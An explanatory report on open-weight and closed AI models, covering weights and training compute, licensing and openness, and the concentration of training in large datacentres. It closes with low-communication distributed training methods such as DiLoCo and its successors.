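# Open-weight and closed AI models: who controls access, and why training compute is concentrated

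## Open weights, closed models and the compute behind them

Anyone can download and run an open-weight AI model. A closed model stays on the computers of its developer, or of a cloud company that hosts it by agreement, and everyone else uses it by sending requests over the internet. The main Claude, GPT and Gemini models are closed; DeepSeek and Kimi, both from Chinese companies, are open-weight. Both kinds are trained the same way, on thousands of specialised chips working together. Few organisations own or can rent enough chips to build a model near the top of the field, so access to chips largely determines who can make one, even when anyone can download the finished model.

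### Weights, training and inference

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token by multiplying and adding very long lists of numbers. Some of these numbers represent the text. The others are the weights, or parameters, which are the same for every user and every question. *Beyond the Binary*, a policy report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), describes weights as capturing what a model has learned. For most practical purposes the weights are the model, and whoever has a copy can run it on suitable hardware. They are stored in ordinary files. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, take up 1.56 terabytes on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (Willison, 2026), a large download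 that still fits on one hard drive.

Training is the computation that sets the weights, which start out random. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program measures how wrong the prediction was (the "loss"), works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the loss, and applies those changes. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later stages, known together as post-training, adjust the weights further with chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program makes whatever led to success more likely. Inference uses the finished weights to produce output, without changing them, every time somebody asks a question.

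### Counting the operations

The amount of computation in a training run follows from simple arithmetic, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out. For each token, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so running a model with N parameters forward over one token costs about 2N operations. Training adds a backward pass, the step that works out how each weight should change, and this costs about twice as much as the forward pass. The total is 6N operations per token, and for D training tokens:

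C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) treats this as the common approximation in the field. The approximation leaves out a term that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, but that term was small for the models Kaplan and colleagues studied. They also found that the loss fell smoothly as compute, C, rose, with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11 per cent. This improvement was small but predictable over many orders of magnitude, which gave developers a reason to keep increasing compute, and they have done so ever since.

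The difference between dense and mixture-of-experts models matters for almost every large open model. A dense model uses all its weights on every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. DeepSeek-V3, released by DeepSeek in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them on each token, according to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Most of its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and each expert has a list of numbers representing the kind of token it suits. The model compares the token with each list to give every expert a score between 0 and 1. The few highest-scoring experts process the token, and the model adds up their outputs in proportion to their scores, along with the output of any shared experts that handle every token.

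Without balancing, a mixture-of-experts model can send most tokens to a few experts while the chips that hold the others sit idle. To prevent this, DeepSeek's engineers add a small bias to each expert's score when the model picks its experts. After each training step, they lower the bias for overloaded experts and raise it for underused ones. Kimi K3 takes the sparse design further. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, and 896 experts, of which 16 process a given token. Activating only some of the parameters reduces the computation per token, but all of them must stay in memory because the next token may need any of the experts.

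For the 6ND rule, then, N should be the active count, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, advises in its guide to such estimates. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Using the full 671 billion parameters would make the compute estimate eighteen times too high. The hardware record gives a rough check. DeepSeek used 2.664 million chip-hours for this stage, running 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for a little under two months. Dividing the compute estimate by the chip-hours gives about 340 trillion useful operations per second per chip, roughly a sixth of the chip's peak rate at 8-bit precision. That is plausible, since chips lose time moving data around and do part of the work at higher, slower precision. DeepSeek put the cost of the whole run at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. That figure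 excludes all the earlier research and trial runs, so it covers only one successful run by a company that already knew how to do it.

The rule covers only the first and traditionally largest stage of training, and it leaves out a growing share of the total compute, so for recent models 6ND is better read as a lower bound. Post-training took only about 5,000 of DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, from October 2026, describes the company's newest model as Kimi K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", much of it for reinforcement learning, in which the model has to generate many attempts before it can learn from them.

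By the same arithmetic, a single use of a model takes far less computation than training it. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 74 billion operations to produce a token, so its users would have to run some 44 trillion tokens through it to match the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations used in its training. No individual will come near that, but the customers of a popular service can together pass it.

### Measuring chips in H100-equivalents

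Chips differ greatly from one generation and maker to the next, so analysts compare stocks of them in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the standard for training in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so a chip with twice the H100's peak counts as two. By this measure, the world's stock had already passed 15 million H100-equivalents when Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

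The H100-equivalent is a convenient but somewhat crude unit because it ignores memory and the links between chips. For example, Nvidia designed the H800, the chip DeepSeek used, for export to China. It has the H100's peak speed at this precision but slower connections, so 2,048 H800s count as 2,048 H100-equivalents even though DeepSeek's engineers had to work hard to get around the slower links. The distortion can be large for inference. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year on an index that includes memory and chip-to-chip communication, while raw compute had grown 2.6-fold.

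### Degrees of openness

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a scale. Lambert (2026), a researcher who helped build one of the most open model families, gives examples from across that scale in the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*.

| What the developer offers | What outsiders can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted service only | Send requests through an app or an API (the interface for other people's software) | Claude, most GPT models |
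| Weights under a custom licence | Download, run and modify, subject to conditions | Kimi K3, Llama 4, Meta's Muse Spark Open |
| Weights under a permissive licence | Download, run, modify, sell and redistribute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek (MIT licence); gpt-oss and Gemma 4 (Apache 2.0) |
| Weights with training data and code | All of the above, and study or repeat the training | OLMo, Pythia, SmolLM |

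Some developers fall between rows. Nvidia publishes much of the data behind its Nemotron models, for instance, but not all of it.

The conditions in custom licences mostly concern money. Willison pointed out that under the Kimi K3 licence, a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over any twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use K3 commercially. Other licences require a credit such as "Built with Llama", or forbid certain uses. It is uncertain how enforceable these conditions are. Lambert says courts have tested little of this, and Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited it. This uncertainty is a good reason to sort models first by whether their weights can be downloaded, and then by licence.

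Many people call all of these models "open-source", as does DeepSeek's own report. In software the term has a stricter meaning, usually taken from the definition maintained by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit. Open-weight models can fall short of that definition in two ways. The licence may discriminate between users or purposes, as Kimi K3's does by treating large hosting companies differently, though its developer, Moonshot, calls the model "open weight". Or the developer may withhold what others would need to rebuild the model, even if the licence is permissive. Source code lets a programmer see how a program works and compile it again, whereas weights are closer to the compiled program, which people can run and alter without being able to reproduce it. This second shortfall is nearly universal. When Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases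 for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), it found none that came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

In the 2010s researchers commonly published their models' weights along with their papers. OpenAI broke with this practice in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. It said people might use the full model to produce deceptive text in bulk. It released larger versions over the following months and the full weights that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only as a hosted service, which became the norm for the strongest models. By contrast, in February 2023 Meta gave the weights of LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week copies were circulating freely online.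 Meta released its successor, Llama 2, that July under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

The centre of open releases then moved to China. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was a reasoning model, which writes out a long train of thought before it answers. Epoch AI judged, in a summary listed on its *Open-weight models* page, that R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1, then a leading closed reasoning model, at a thirtieth of the cost. Lambert's timeline includes nine landmark releases after R1, and all but OpenAI's gpt-oss, from August 2025, are Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the company billed as the first open model in the three-trillion-parameter class, followed in July 2026. Willison found that by the day its weights appeared, seven companies were already selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

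### The leading models in December 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December, compares open-weight and closed models using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the closed models with a score of 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight models with 337, a level that a closed model had reached about three months earlier. The highest-scoring American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, with 323.

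K3.1 Pro also shows how a model can change category. Moonshot sold it as a hosted service from 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, a release reported in TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). For those twelve days it was a closed model, though Moonshot had promised to release the weights. Its standing also shifted quickly. When it first appeared, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only one closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, was ahead of it on Artificial Analysis's main index, but Fable 5.2 was not yet out.

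Rankings also depend on the test. In the results Amazon (2026) published with the release of Ergo, K3.1 Pro beats Fable 5.2 by 77.9 to 75.2 on DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering. On Amazon's private set of very long tasks, Fable 5.2 scores 72.6, Ergo 20.5 and K3.1 Pro 13.1. Amazon designed that test and had a product to sell, which is a reason for caution about Ergo's lead over K3.1 Pro, but it hardly explains why Fable 5.2, a competitor's closed model, scored so far above both. All these rankings cover only public models, and as Raschka points out, developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

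### Who can train, who can run, who can stop

Arguments about open models often mix three questions, one of which is who can train a model of a given strength. That depends on chips, data and know-how, and publishing weights has a limited effect on it. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 gets the result of Moonshot's training run but not the means to repeat it. They can train the model further, however, and adjusting finished weights can take a tiny fraction of the work of producing them.

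Only the developer and its chosen hosts can run a closed model, whatever hardware anyone else owns. Anyone with enough memory can run an open-weight model, but the amount needed varies widely. Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models fit on a personal device. Kimi K3's weights alone, at 1.56 terabytes, would fill the memory of about twenty H100s. That rules out households, but plenty of companies and universities could run it.

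Open-weight and closed models also differ in who can stop someone from using them. Anthropic can cut off a customer's access to Claude by closing their account. Moonshot can close an account too, but the customer can move to another host of the same model the same day, or run a copy themselves if they have the hardware. Hedlin, who wants more American open-weight models, concedes that they have no "kill switch". Most people who use a large open model rent access from a host, and any single host can turn them away. But once the weights are released, neither Moonshot nor any host can withdraw the copies that other people already have.

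## Why frontier training runs are concentrated in large datacentres

A single H800 chip would have needed about 300 years for the main stage of DeepSeek-V3's training. DeepSeek finished in under two months by dividing the work among 2,048 chips. Those chips had to exchange results constantly, which is the main technical reason companies put training chips close together.

### One training step on many chips

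Training proceeds in steps. In each step the chips process one batch of text and then change the weights once. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, put the usual batch at roughly one to ten million tokens, and they work through a step for a model small enough to fit on a single chip. It has about 128 million parameters, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2. They spread a batch of 524,288 tokens over eight GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of chip most widely used for AI), each with its own copy of the model. The step then runs as follows:

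1. The training program splits the batch into eight shares of 65,536 tokens, one for each GPU.
2. Each GPU runs its share forward through its copy of the model and measures the loss. It then runs backward to find the gradients, which are numbers, one per weight, for how the loss would change if that weight changed. A full share does not fit in memory, so the GPU processes it in two halves and adds up the gradients.
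3. The GPUs combine their gradients, so that all eight end up with the same totals.
4. Each GPU uses those totals to update its copy of the weights. The eight copies stay identical, and the next step can begin.

The third stage uses the network. There are as many gradients as weights, so at two bytes each they take up 256 megabytes. If every GPU sent its full set to the seven others, each would send about 1.8 gigabytes. Engineers usually avoid this with a ring all-reduce. The GPUs form a ring and cut the gradients into eight pieces. Each GPU passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After seven rounds each GPU holds the finished total for one piece, and seven more rounds carry the totals to everyone. Each GPU sends 448 megabytes this way. Adding GPUs would raise this figure, but never above twice the size of the gradients, so the traffic per GPU depends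 mostly on the size of the model.

### Splitting the model as well as the data

This method, data parallelism, works on its own only if a whole model fits on each chip, and large models are far too big for that. Avesani and colleagues estimate that training often takes four to ten times as much memory as the weights alone, because the chips must also hold gradients, intermediate results and the records used to calculate each update. At two bytes per weight, DeepSeek-V3 would need between 5 and 13 terabytes, while an Nvidia H200 holds about 140 gigabytes. Engineers therefore divide the model across chips too, in three main ways.

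Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers, the successive stages of its calculation. One GPU holds the first few layers and passes its results, called activations, to the GPU holding the next few. Gradients return along the same chain during the backward pass. In the example, about 50 megabytes cross each boundary in each direction for every 32,768 tokens. This traffic is light and runs only between neighbouring GPUs, but GPUs late in the chain are idle until the first activations reach them, and early ones are then idle until the gradients come back. Splitting the batch into smaller pieces keeps more of the GPUs busy.

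Tensor parallelism divides the calculations within each layer. These are mostly multiplications by large tables of weights, and each GPU holds a slice of every table. The GPUs must combine their partial results before continuing, which typically takes two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. In the example, they exchange 50 megabytes every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass, whereas data parallelism needs one exchange of 256 megabytes per step for the same model.

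Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs. Each token's activations travel to the GPUs with its chosen experts and back again. In the Nvidia paper *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) point out that this traffic has a ceiling, since a token never goes to more GPUs than it has chosen experts. Tensor-parallel traffic keeps growing with the size of the group. Expert-parallel groups can therefore be much larger, although the network still limits them in practice. When the Korean company SK Telecom trained its model A.X K1, its engineers spread the experts over groups of eight GPUs. They report in the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) that larger groups brought no proportional gain, mainly because of the network.

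| Method | What each chip holds | What the chips exchange | How often | Usual link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | A slice of every layer | Partial results | Several times per layer | Inside a server or rack |
| Expert | Some of the experts | Activations of the tokens sent to each expert | Twice per expert layer in each pass | Inside a rack, or a fast network in the building |
| Pipeline | Some consecutive layers | Activations and their gradients | Once each way per piece of the batch | Between servers or racks |
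| Data | A copy of the model, or of one part of it | Gradients for the weights | Once per step | Between racks, or between sites |

Large runs combine several of these methods. A.X K1's training used sixteen pipeline stages, expert groups of eight and data parallelism, but no tensor parallelism, because the model fitted in memory without it. The run started on 1,024 H200s, grew to 1,536 after several days and took about 73 days. Engineers who use tensor parallelism try to keep each group inside one server and use the slower network between servers for pipeline and data-parallel traffic, according to *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025).

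Even in the newest datacentres, links within a rack are much faster than links between racks. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the company's Fairwater datacentre near Atlanta, where each rack holds up to 72 GPUs joined at 1.8 terabytes per second by NVLink, Nvidia's short-range connection. GPUs in different racks communicate at 800 gigabits (0.1 terabytes) per second, which is roughly a tenth of the NVLink speed or less, depending on whether the NVLink figure counts both directions.

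A single cluster can grow a long way before communication slows it down, if the work is placed carefully across its chips. Fan and colleagues trained a two-trillion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs. They kept the most frequent exchanges on fast links and sent data ahead of time so that it arrived before the chips needed it. Tripling the number of GPUs from 4,096, with the work growing in proportion, reduced efficiency by only 2 per cent. The system performed 13 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second. At that rate, the main stage of DeepSeek-V3's training would take about three days.

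### Five thousand years over a home connection

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) includes a simple calculation of what happens without such links. Suppose that volunteers train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, using plain data parallelism over home internet connections that upload at 60 megabits per second. Each gradient takes 32 bits, and the all-reduce sends roughly twice the full set:

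2 × (671 × 10⁹) × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10⁶ bits per second) ≈ 716,000 seconds

The exchange for one update would therefore take about 8 days. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, or about 235,000 updates. At 8 days each, the exchanges would take about 5,000 years. This estimate excludes computing time and generously assumes that every volunteer has several terabytes of memory for a full copy of the model.

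An update would take 107 seconds over a 400-gigabit link, a common speed for a port in an AI datacentre, and the whole run would take about 290 days. This is almost 7,000 times faster than the home connection but still too slow to be useful. DeepSeek's real run averaged about 20 seconds per update, including computing, so a single 400-gigabit link would leave the chips idle most of the time.

Datacentres get round this by using many links at once. Each copy of the model spans many chips, and each chip sends only the gradients for its own part. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, one rack of Nvidia's GB200 system has 72 external 400-gigabit ports. With all of them in use, the same exchange takes 1.5 seconds, or four days over the whole run. Engineers can halve that time by using 16-bit gradients, and they can avoid waiting for much of the rest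 by sending gradients for some layers while the chips are still computing others.

These calculations all assume that chips exchange data after every batch. In low-communication training methods such as DiLoCo, distant groups of chips exchange data only rarely, which makes slow links much more usable.

### Delay, failures and heat

More fibre lets a connection carry more data but doesn't make a signal arrive sooner. Light in ordinary optical fibre covers a kilometre in about 5 microseconds, so a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres. That is too slow for a tensor-parallel exchange that has to happen every 1.5 milliseconds, but fast enough for an exchange of gradients every 20 seconds. Delay also matters inside buildings, and Microsoft gave its Atlanta datacentre two storeys partly to shorten the cables between racks.

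A synchronised run also moves at the pace of its slowest part. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) examined records from a ByteDance training cluster from January to May 2024. The researchers estimated how fast each job would have run without its slow workers (stragglers), and found that stragglers had slowed 42.5 per cent of jobs by at least a tenth. According to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which summarises that work, the main causes were uneven division of the work and pauses in the software, with faulty hardware playing a smaller part. Moving chips into one building does little about the main causes. It helps more with hardware problems, because the operator can install matching chips, keep technicians on hand to replace bad ones, and avoid long-distance links that might themselves slow down or fail.

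Outright failures are also routine at this scale. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 would lose one about every 26 minutes. *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* (Koley and Singh, 2026) explains that one stalled machine can halt an entire run. Operators then have to find the fault, isolate the machine and restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. Google's network now automates the first two steps.

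Tightly packed chips produce a lot of heat, and a large site can share cooling equipment among them. Each rack at Microsoft's Atlanta site draws about 140 kilowatts. Liquid carries the heat from the chips to one central chiller plant, in a closed loop that Microsoft expects to run on the same water for six years or more. The chips in a synchronised run tend to compute and wait at the same time, so the site's electricity demand can swing sharply, by hundreds of megawatts in the largest clusters. To protect the grid, Microsoft runs extra computation when demand drops, limits the GPUs' power and stores energy on site.

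Limited electricity is also a reason to spread training across several sites, because few places can supply several gigawatts to a single customer. So far, though, companies have mostly built the largest sites they could find power for.

### The largest sites in late 2026

Epoch AI tracks AI datacentres through satellite images, permits and company statements. It counts buildings as one site if they have a common owner or operator and stand within about 10 kilometres of one another. In late November 2026 its five largest sites by computing capacity were:

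| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Power for computing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

The number of physical chips is smaller than the number of H100 equivalents. If Colossus 2 contained only Nvidia GB200s, each with the computing capacity of about 2.5 H100s, it would hold about 590,000 of them. The site has about 720 times the computing capacity of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3. Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 per cent to the power figures.

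The power figures in the table are estimates. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI expects a figure to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, which is too imprecise to rank sites of similar size. Epoch AI also warns that a site need not serve a single training run. Its operator may divide it among customers or use much of it for inference, so the table shows the capacity available for a run, not the size of any actual run.

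The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, when it stood at about 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled about every ten months. Computing capacity can grow faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt. Larger sites are under construction, and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

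### Many places, one owner

People often confuse concentrating training chips in one place with concentrating control of them in one company. The two have mostly gone together so far, but the technical reasons for keeping chips close are much stronger for some kinds of data exchange than for others. A company can therefore train one model across several sites by keeping tensor, expert and pipeline traffic inside each site, giving every site a full copy of the model, and sending only gradients between sites.

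Epoch AI worked out what it would take to spread a 10-gigawatt training run across many datacentres. The run would have about six times as much power for computing hardware as Colossus 2 has now. The hypothetical design puts a datacentre near each of 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and joins the datacentres in a ring with 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. Together they would hold about 3.7 million GPUs, which could perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days. That is enough to train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, on 2,000 trillion tokens.

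The design depends on how long the sites spend exchanging gradients compared with computing. A larger batch means fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size, extra tokens add little to what the model learns from each batch. The designers extrapolated from earlier research to estimate a useful limit of 1.1 billion tokens per batch for a run this large. At that size, the run needs 1.8 million updates, each taking 4.8 seconds of computing. They wanted the exchange to add no more than 5 per cent to that time, or about a quarter of a second per update.

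At 16 bits per gradient, training a 72-trillion-parameter model means sending about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits in each exchange, which takes about 190 milliseconds over links of 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) per second. The signal's trip round the ring adds 24 milliseconds, bringing the total to about 220 milliseconds, which is within the target. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would take at most five extra days.

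Links of that speed would carry thirty times as much as MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but would add little to the cost of the project. The designers estimate that the fibre would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million. The total of $410 million is less than 1 per cent of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the datacentres, and the racks of chips would cost about another $150 billion.

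The calculation is fairly convincing about bandwidth and latency, partly because some of its assumptions are pessimistic. It treats the whole run as pretraining, the first and most communication-heavy stage, although much of the computing in a real project would go to reinforcement learning and generating data, which are easier to spread across sites. It is weaker on practical matters, because it assumes that each site can coordinate its own chips and leaves out the cost of permits for laying fibre across many states and of the extra failures that long links would bring. The designers expect companies to prefer single campuses while they can get the power, and to link sites when they cannot.

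The largest cloud companies already link sites. Google trained Gemini Ultra, which it announced in 2023, across several datacentres, according to an extract from the model's technical report that HackerNoon republished. It divided the model within "superpods" of tightly linked chips and used data parallelism between them, as in Epoch AI's design. Google has since expanded this approach. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes superpods of 9,600 of Google's own chips, a network that joins 134,000 chips, and software that can run more than a million as one training cluster, which Google Cloud explains would span several datacentre sites. These figures describe capacity rather than a particular run. Google spreads training across sites because of power. Koley and Singh observe that electricity is far harder to move than data over fibre.

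Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, several states apart, with a dedicated fibre network so that they can work on the same training job. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* attributes this distance to the availability of land and power. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said that training had to be able to span regions, and that the only reason others had not met this problem was that they had not reached Microsoft's scale.

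In each of these systems, one company runs all the sites and the network between them. Microsoft can train a model in two states, for itself or for a customer such as OpenAI, without involving another datacentre owner. The same would be true of the 23-site design. Its chips would be near 23 power plants, but one buyer would still need about $240 billion for buildings and hardware. Linking sites gives a company more places to get electricity, but it does very little for a developer that cannot afford the chips.

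Separate owners could in principle link their sites in the same way. In *Pooling Europe's compute*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) consider this for Europe, where many clusters are too small for frontier training on their own. They conclude that distributed training would ease the shortage of power at individual European sites and make it easier for governments to agree, since more countries could host part of the system. However, it would add no chips. They put Europe's working capacity at about 123,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 alone holds now.

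## Training over slow connections and how far it can go

Exchanging gradients after every batch over a slow connection takes far longer than the computing itself. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) proposed DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), in which groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before merging their updates to the model. Google has since developed the method for its own datacentres. Several small companies use it or something similar to train models on chips that outsiders contribute over the internet.

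### The DiLoCo algorithm

Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and its own share of the data. Links inside a group are fast, and only the links between groups are slow. With k groups, one round runs as follows:

1. Every group starts from the same weights, θ.
2. Each group trains its copy for H steps without contacting the others, where H can be as high as about 500. It uses AdamW, the most common optimiser (the rule for turning gradients into changes in the weights) for language models.
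3. Each group subtracts its new weights, θᵢ, from the starting weights and sends the difference, which is one number per weight.
4. The system averages the differences: Δ = (1/k) × Σ(θ − θᵢ).
5. A second, outer optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates the shared weights.
6. Every group receives the new weights, and the next round begins.

The outer optimiser is Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total, v, of past differences. Changes that recur from round to round build up, while those that point in opposite directions cancel out. In its common form the update is:

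v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

Here μ controls how slowly old differences fade and η controls the step size. If μ is 0 and η is 1, the groups average their weights, which gives a much worse model. If H is 1 and the inner optimiser is plain gradient descent, DiLoCo becomes ordinary data parallelism.

Douillard and colleagues used eight groups to train a model with 150 million parameters, with each group taking 500 local steps per round. They measured perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data parallelism, which used the same computing, data and training time but communicated 500 times as often. A single group doing eight times as many updates reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. These results come from small models, none above 400 million parameters. The researchers also tuned only the outer optimiser, which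 may have favoured DiLoCo.

For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 trained over home connections, taking 500 local steps between exchanges would reduce the number of exchanges from 235,000 to 470. At 8 days each, those exchanges would still take more than ten years.

### What drifting apart costs

During a round, each group's copy of the model diverges from the others, and merging the copies keeps only part of what each has learned. The waste grows with the number of groups. In the 2023 tests, 64 groups used eight times as much computing and data as 8 groups, but perplexity fell only from 15.02 to 14.96.

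Epoch AI used results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) to estimate that going from one group to eight reduces performance about as much as cutting the training compute 1.5-fold. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 groups would need about 6 times the compute of a centralised run, since 10,000 is about 8^4.4 and 1.5^4.4 is about 6. Epoch AI acknowledges that this extrapolation is naive. The largest DiLoCo-style run so far merged the work of at most 20 groups at a time.

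### Smaller messages, sent in the background

Most refinements to DiLoCo shrink the messages or send them while training continues. Quantisation rounds each number so that it needs fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 32. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Sparsification alone would discard many small but consistent changes, so each group stores what it did not send and adds it to the next round's difference, a technique called error feedback.

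SparseLoCo combines all three techniques with DiLoCo. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how they used it to train a 72-billion-parameter model. They divided the differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent the 64 largest from each block, using 2 bits for a number's value and 12 bits for its position:

64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits, instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

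This makes the message 146 times smaller. For the whole model, it shrinks from 288 gigabytes to about 2.

Another weakness of plain DiLoCo is that it sends everything at once, so the links sit idle for most of a round and are then overloaded. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the weights into fragments that synchronise at different times. Each group keeps computing while a fragment is in transit, then applies the merged version a few steps late, which does little harm if the delay is short. Epoch AI estimates that Streaming DiLoCo with 4-bit numbers needs about 100 times less bandwidth than ordinary data parallelism.

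### Decoupled DiLoCo

Even with streaming, every group has to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a method that removes this requirement. A central program called the syncer holds the shared weights and runs on ordinary processors. The groups train continuously and report to the syncer how many steps they have taken and how many tokens they have processed.

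When a fragment is due, the syncer waits for a minimum number of groups to report, which can be one. It then gives the others a short grace window, provided it fits within time the groups are spending on computation anyway. It merges the fragment from every group that reported, giving more weight to those that processed more tokens, and sends the result back. A failed group misses some merges and rejoins later.

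The Google team tested the grace window by running eight groups on two generations of the company's chips, which work at different speeds. Waiting for all eight groups kept the chips usefully busy 84 per cent of the time. Merging as soon as one group reported raised this to 100 per cent, but the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With the grace window, the chips stayed fully busy and the score was 37.0.

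The team also simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so one failed about every 26 seconds. Eight decoupled groups spent 88 per cent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for a conventional system that could drop failed chips and keep running.

The method has also worked over real distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. Datacentres can get links of that speed without building new fibre. On benchmarks, models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1 per cent and conventionally trained ones 64.4 per cent.

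Despite those scores, the method could still need 1.5 times as much compute as conventional training. By the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured, training a model with a third less compute raises its loss by only about 2 per cent, which average benchmark scores can easily hide. The Google team found that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow, but its published comparisons all use models far smaller than those at the frontier.

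### Splitting the model across small machines

In DiLoCo, every group needs enough memory for the whole model, which excludes someone with a single gaming card. Pluralis Research, a company that wants people to train models collectively, instead splits the model across machines. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, over 40 days in May and June 2026. Each machine held one of seven pipeline stages.

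Pipeline traffic is light by datacentre standards but heavy for a home connection. At each boundary between machines, 4,096 tokens with 5,120 numbers each amount to 671 megabits, which take more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. The designers therefore restricted what each layer could add to a token's representation, so that about a hundredth as many numbers could describe it completely. Each machine sends only those numbers, and the next machine reconstructs the full representation exactly. The restricted model has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, compared with about 12 billion for an unrestricted model of the same shape.

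Machines that hold the same stage also have to keep their copies of its weights similar. Every 20 steps, they average a different twentieth of the weights in the background, so they average each weight once every 400 steps.

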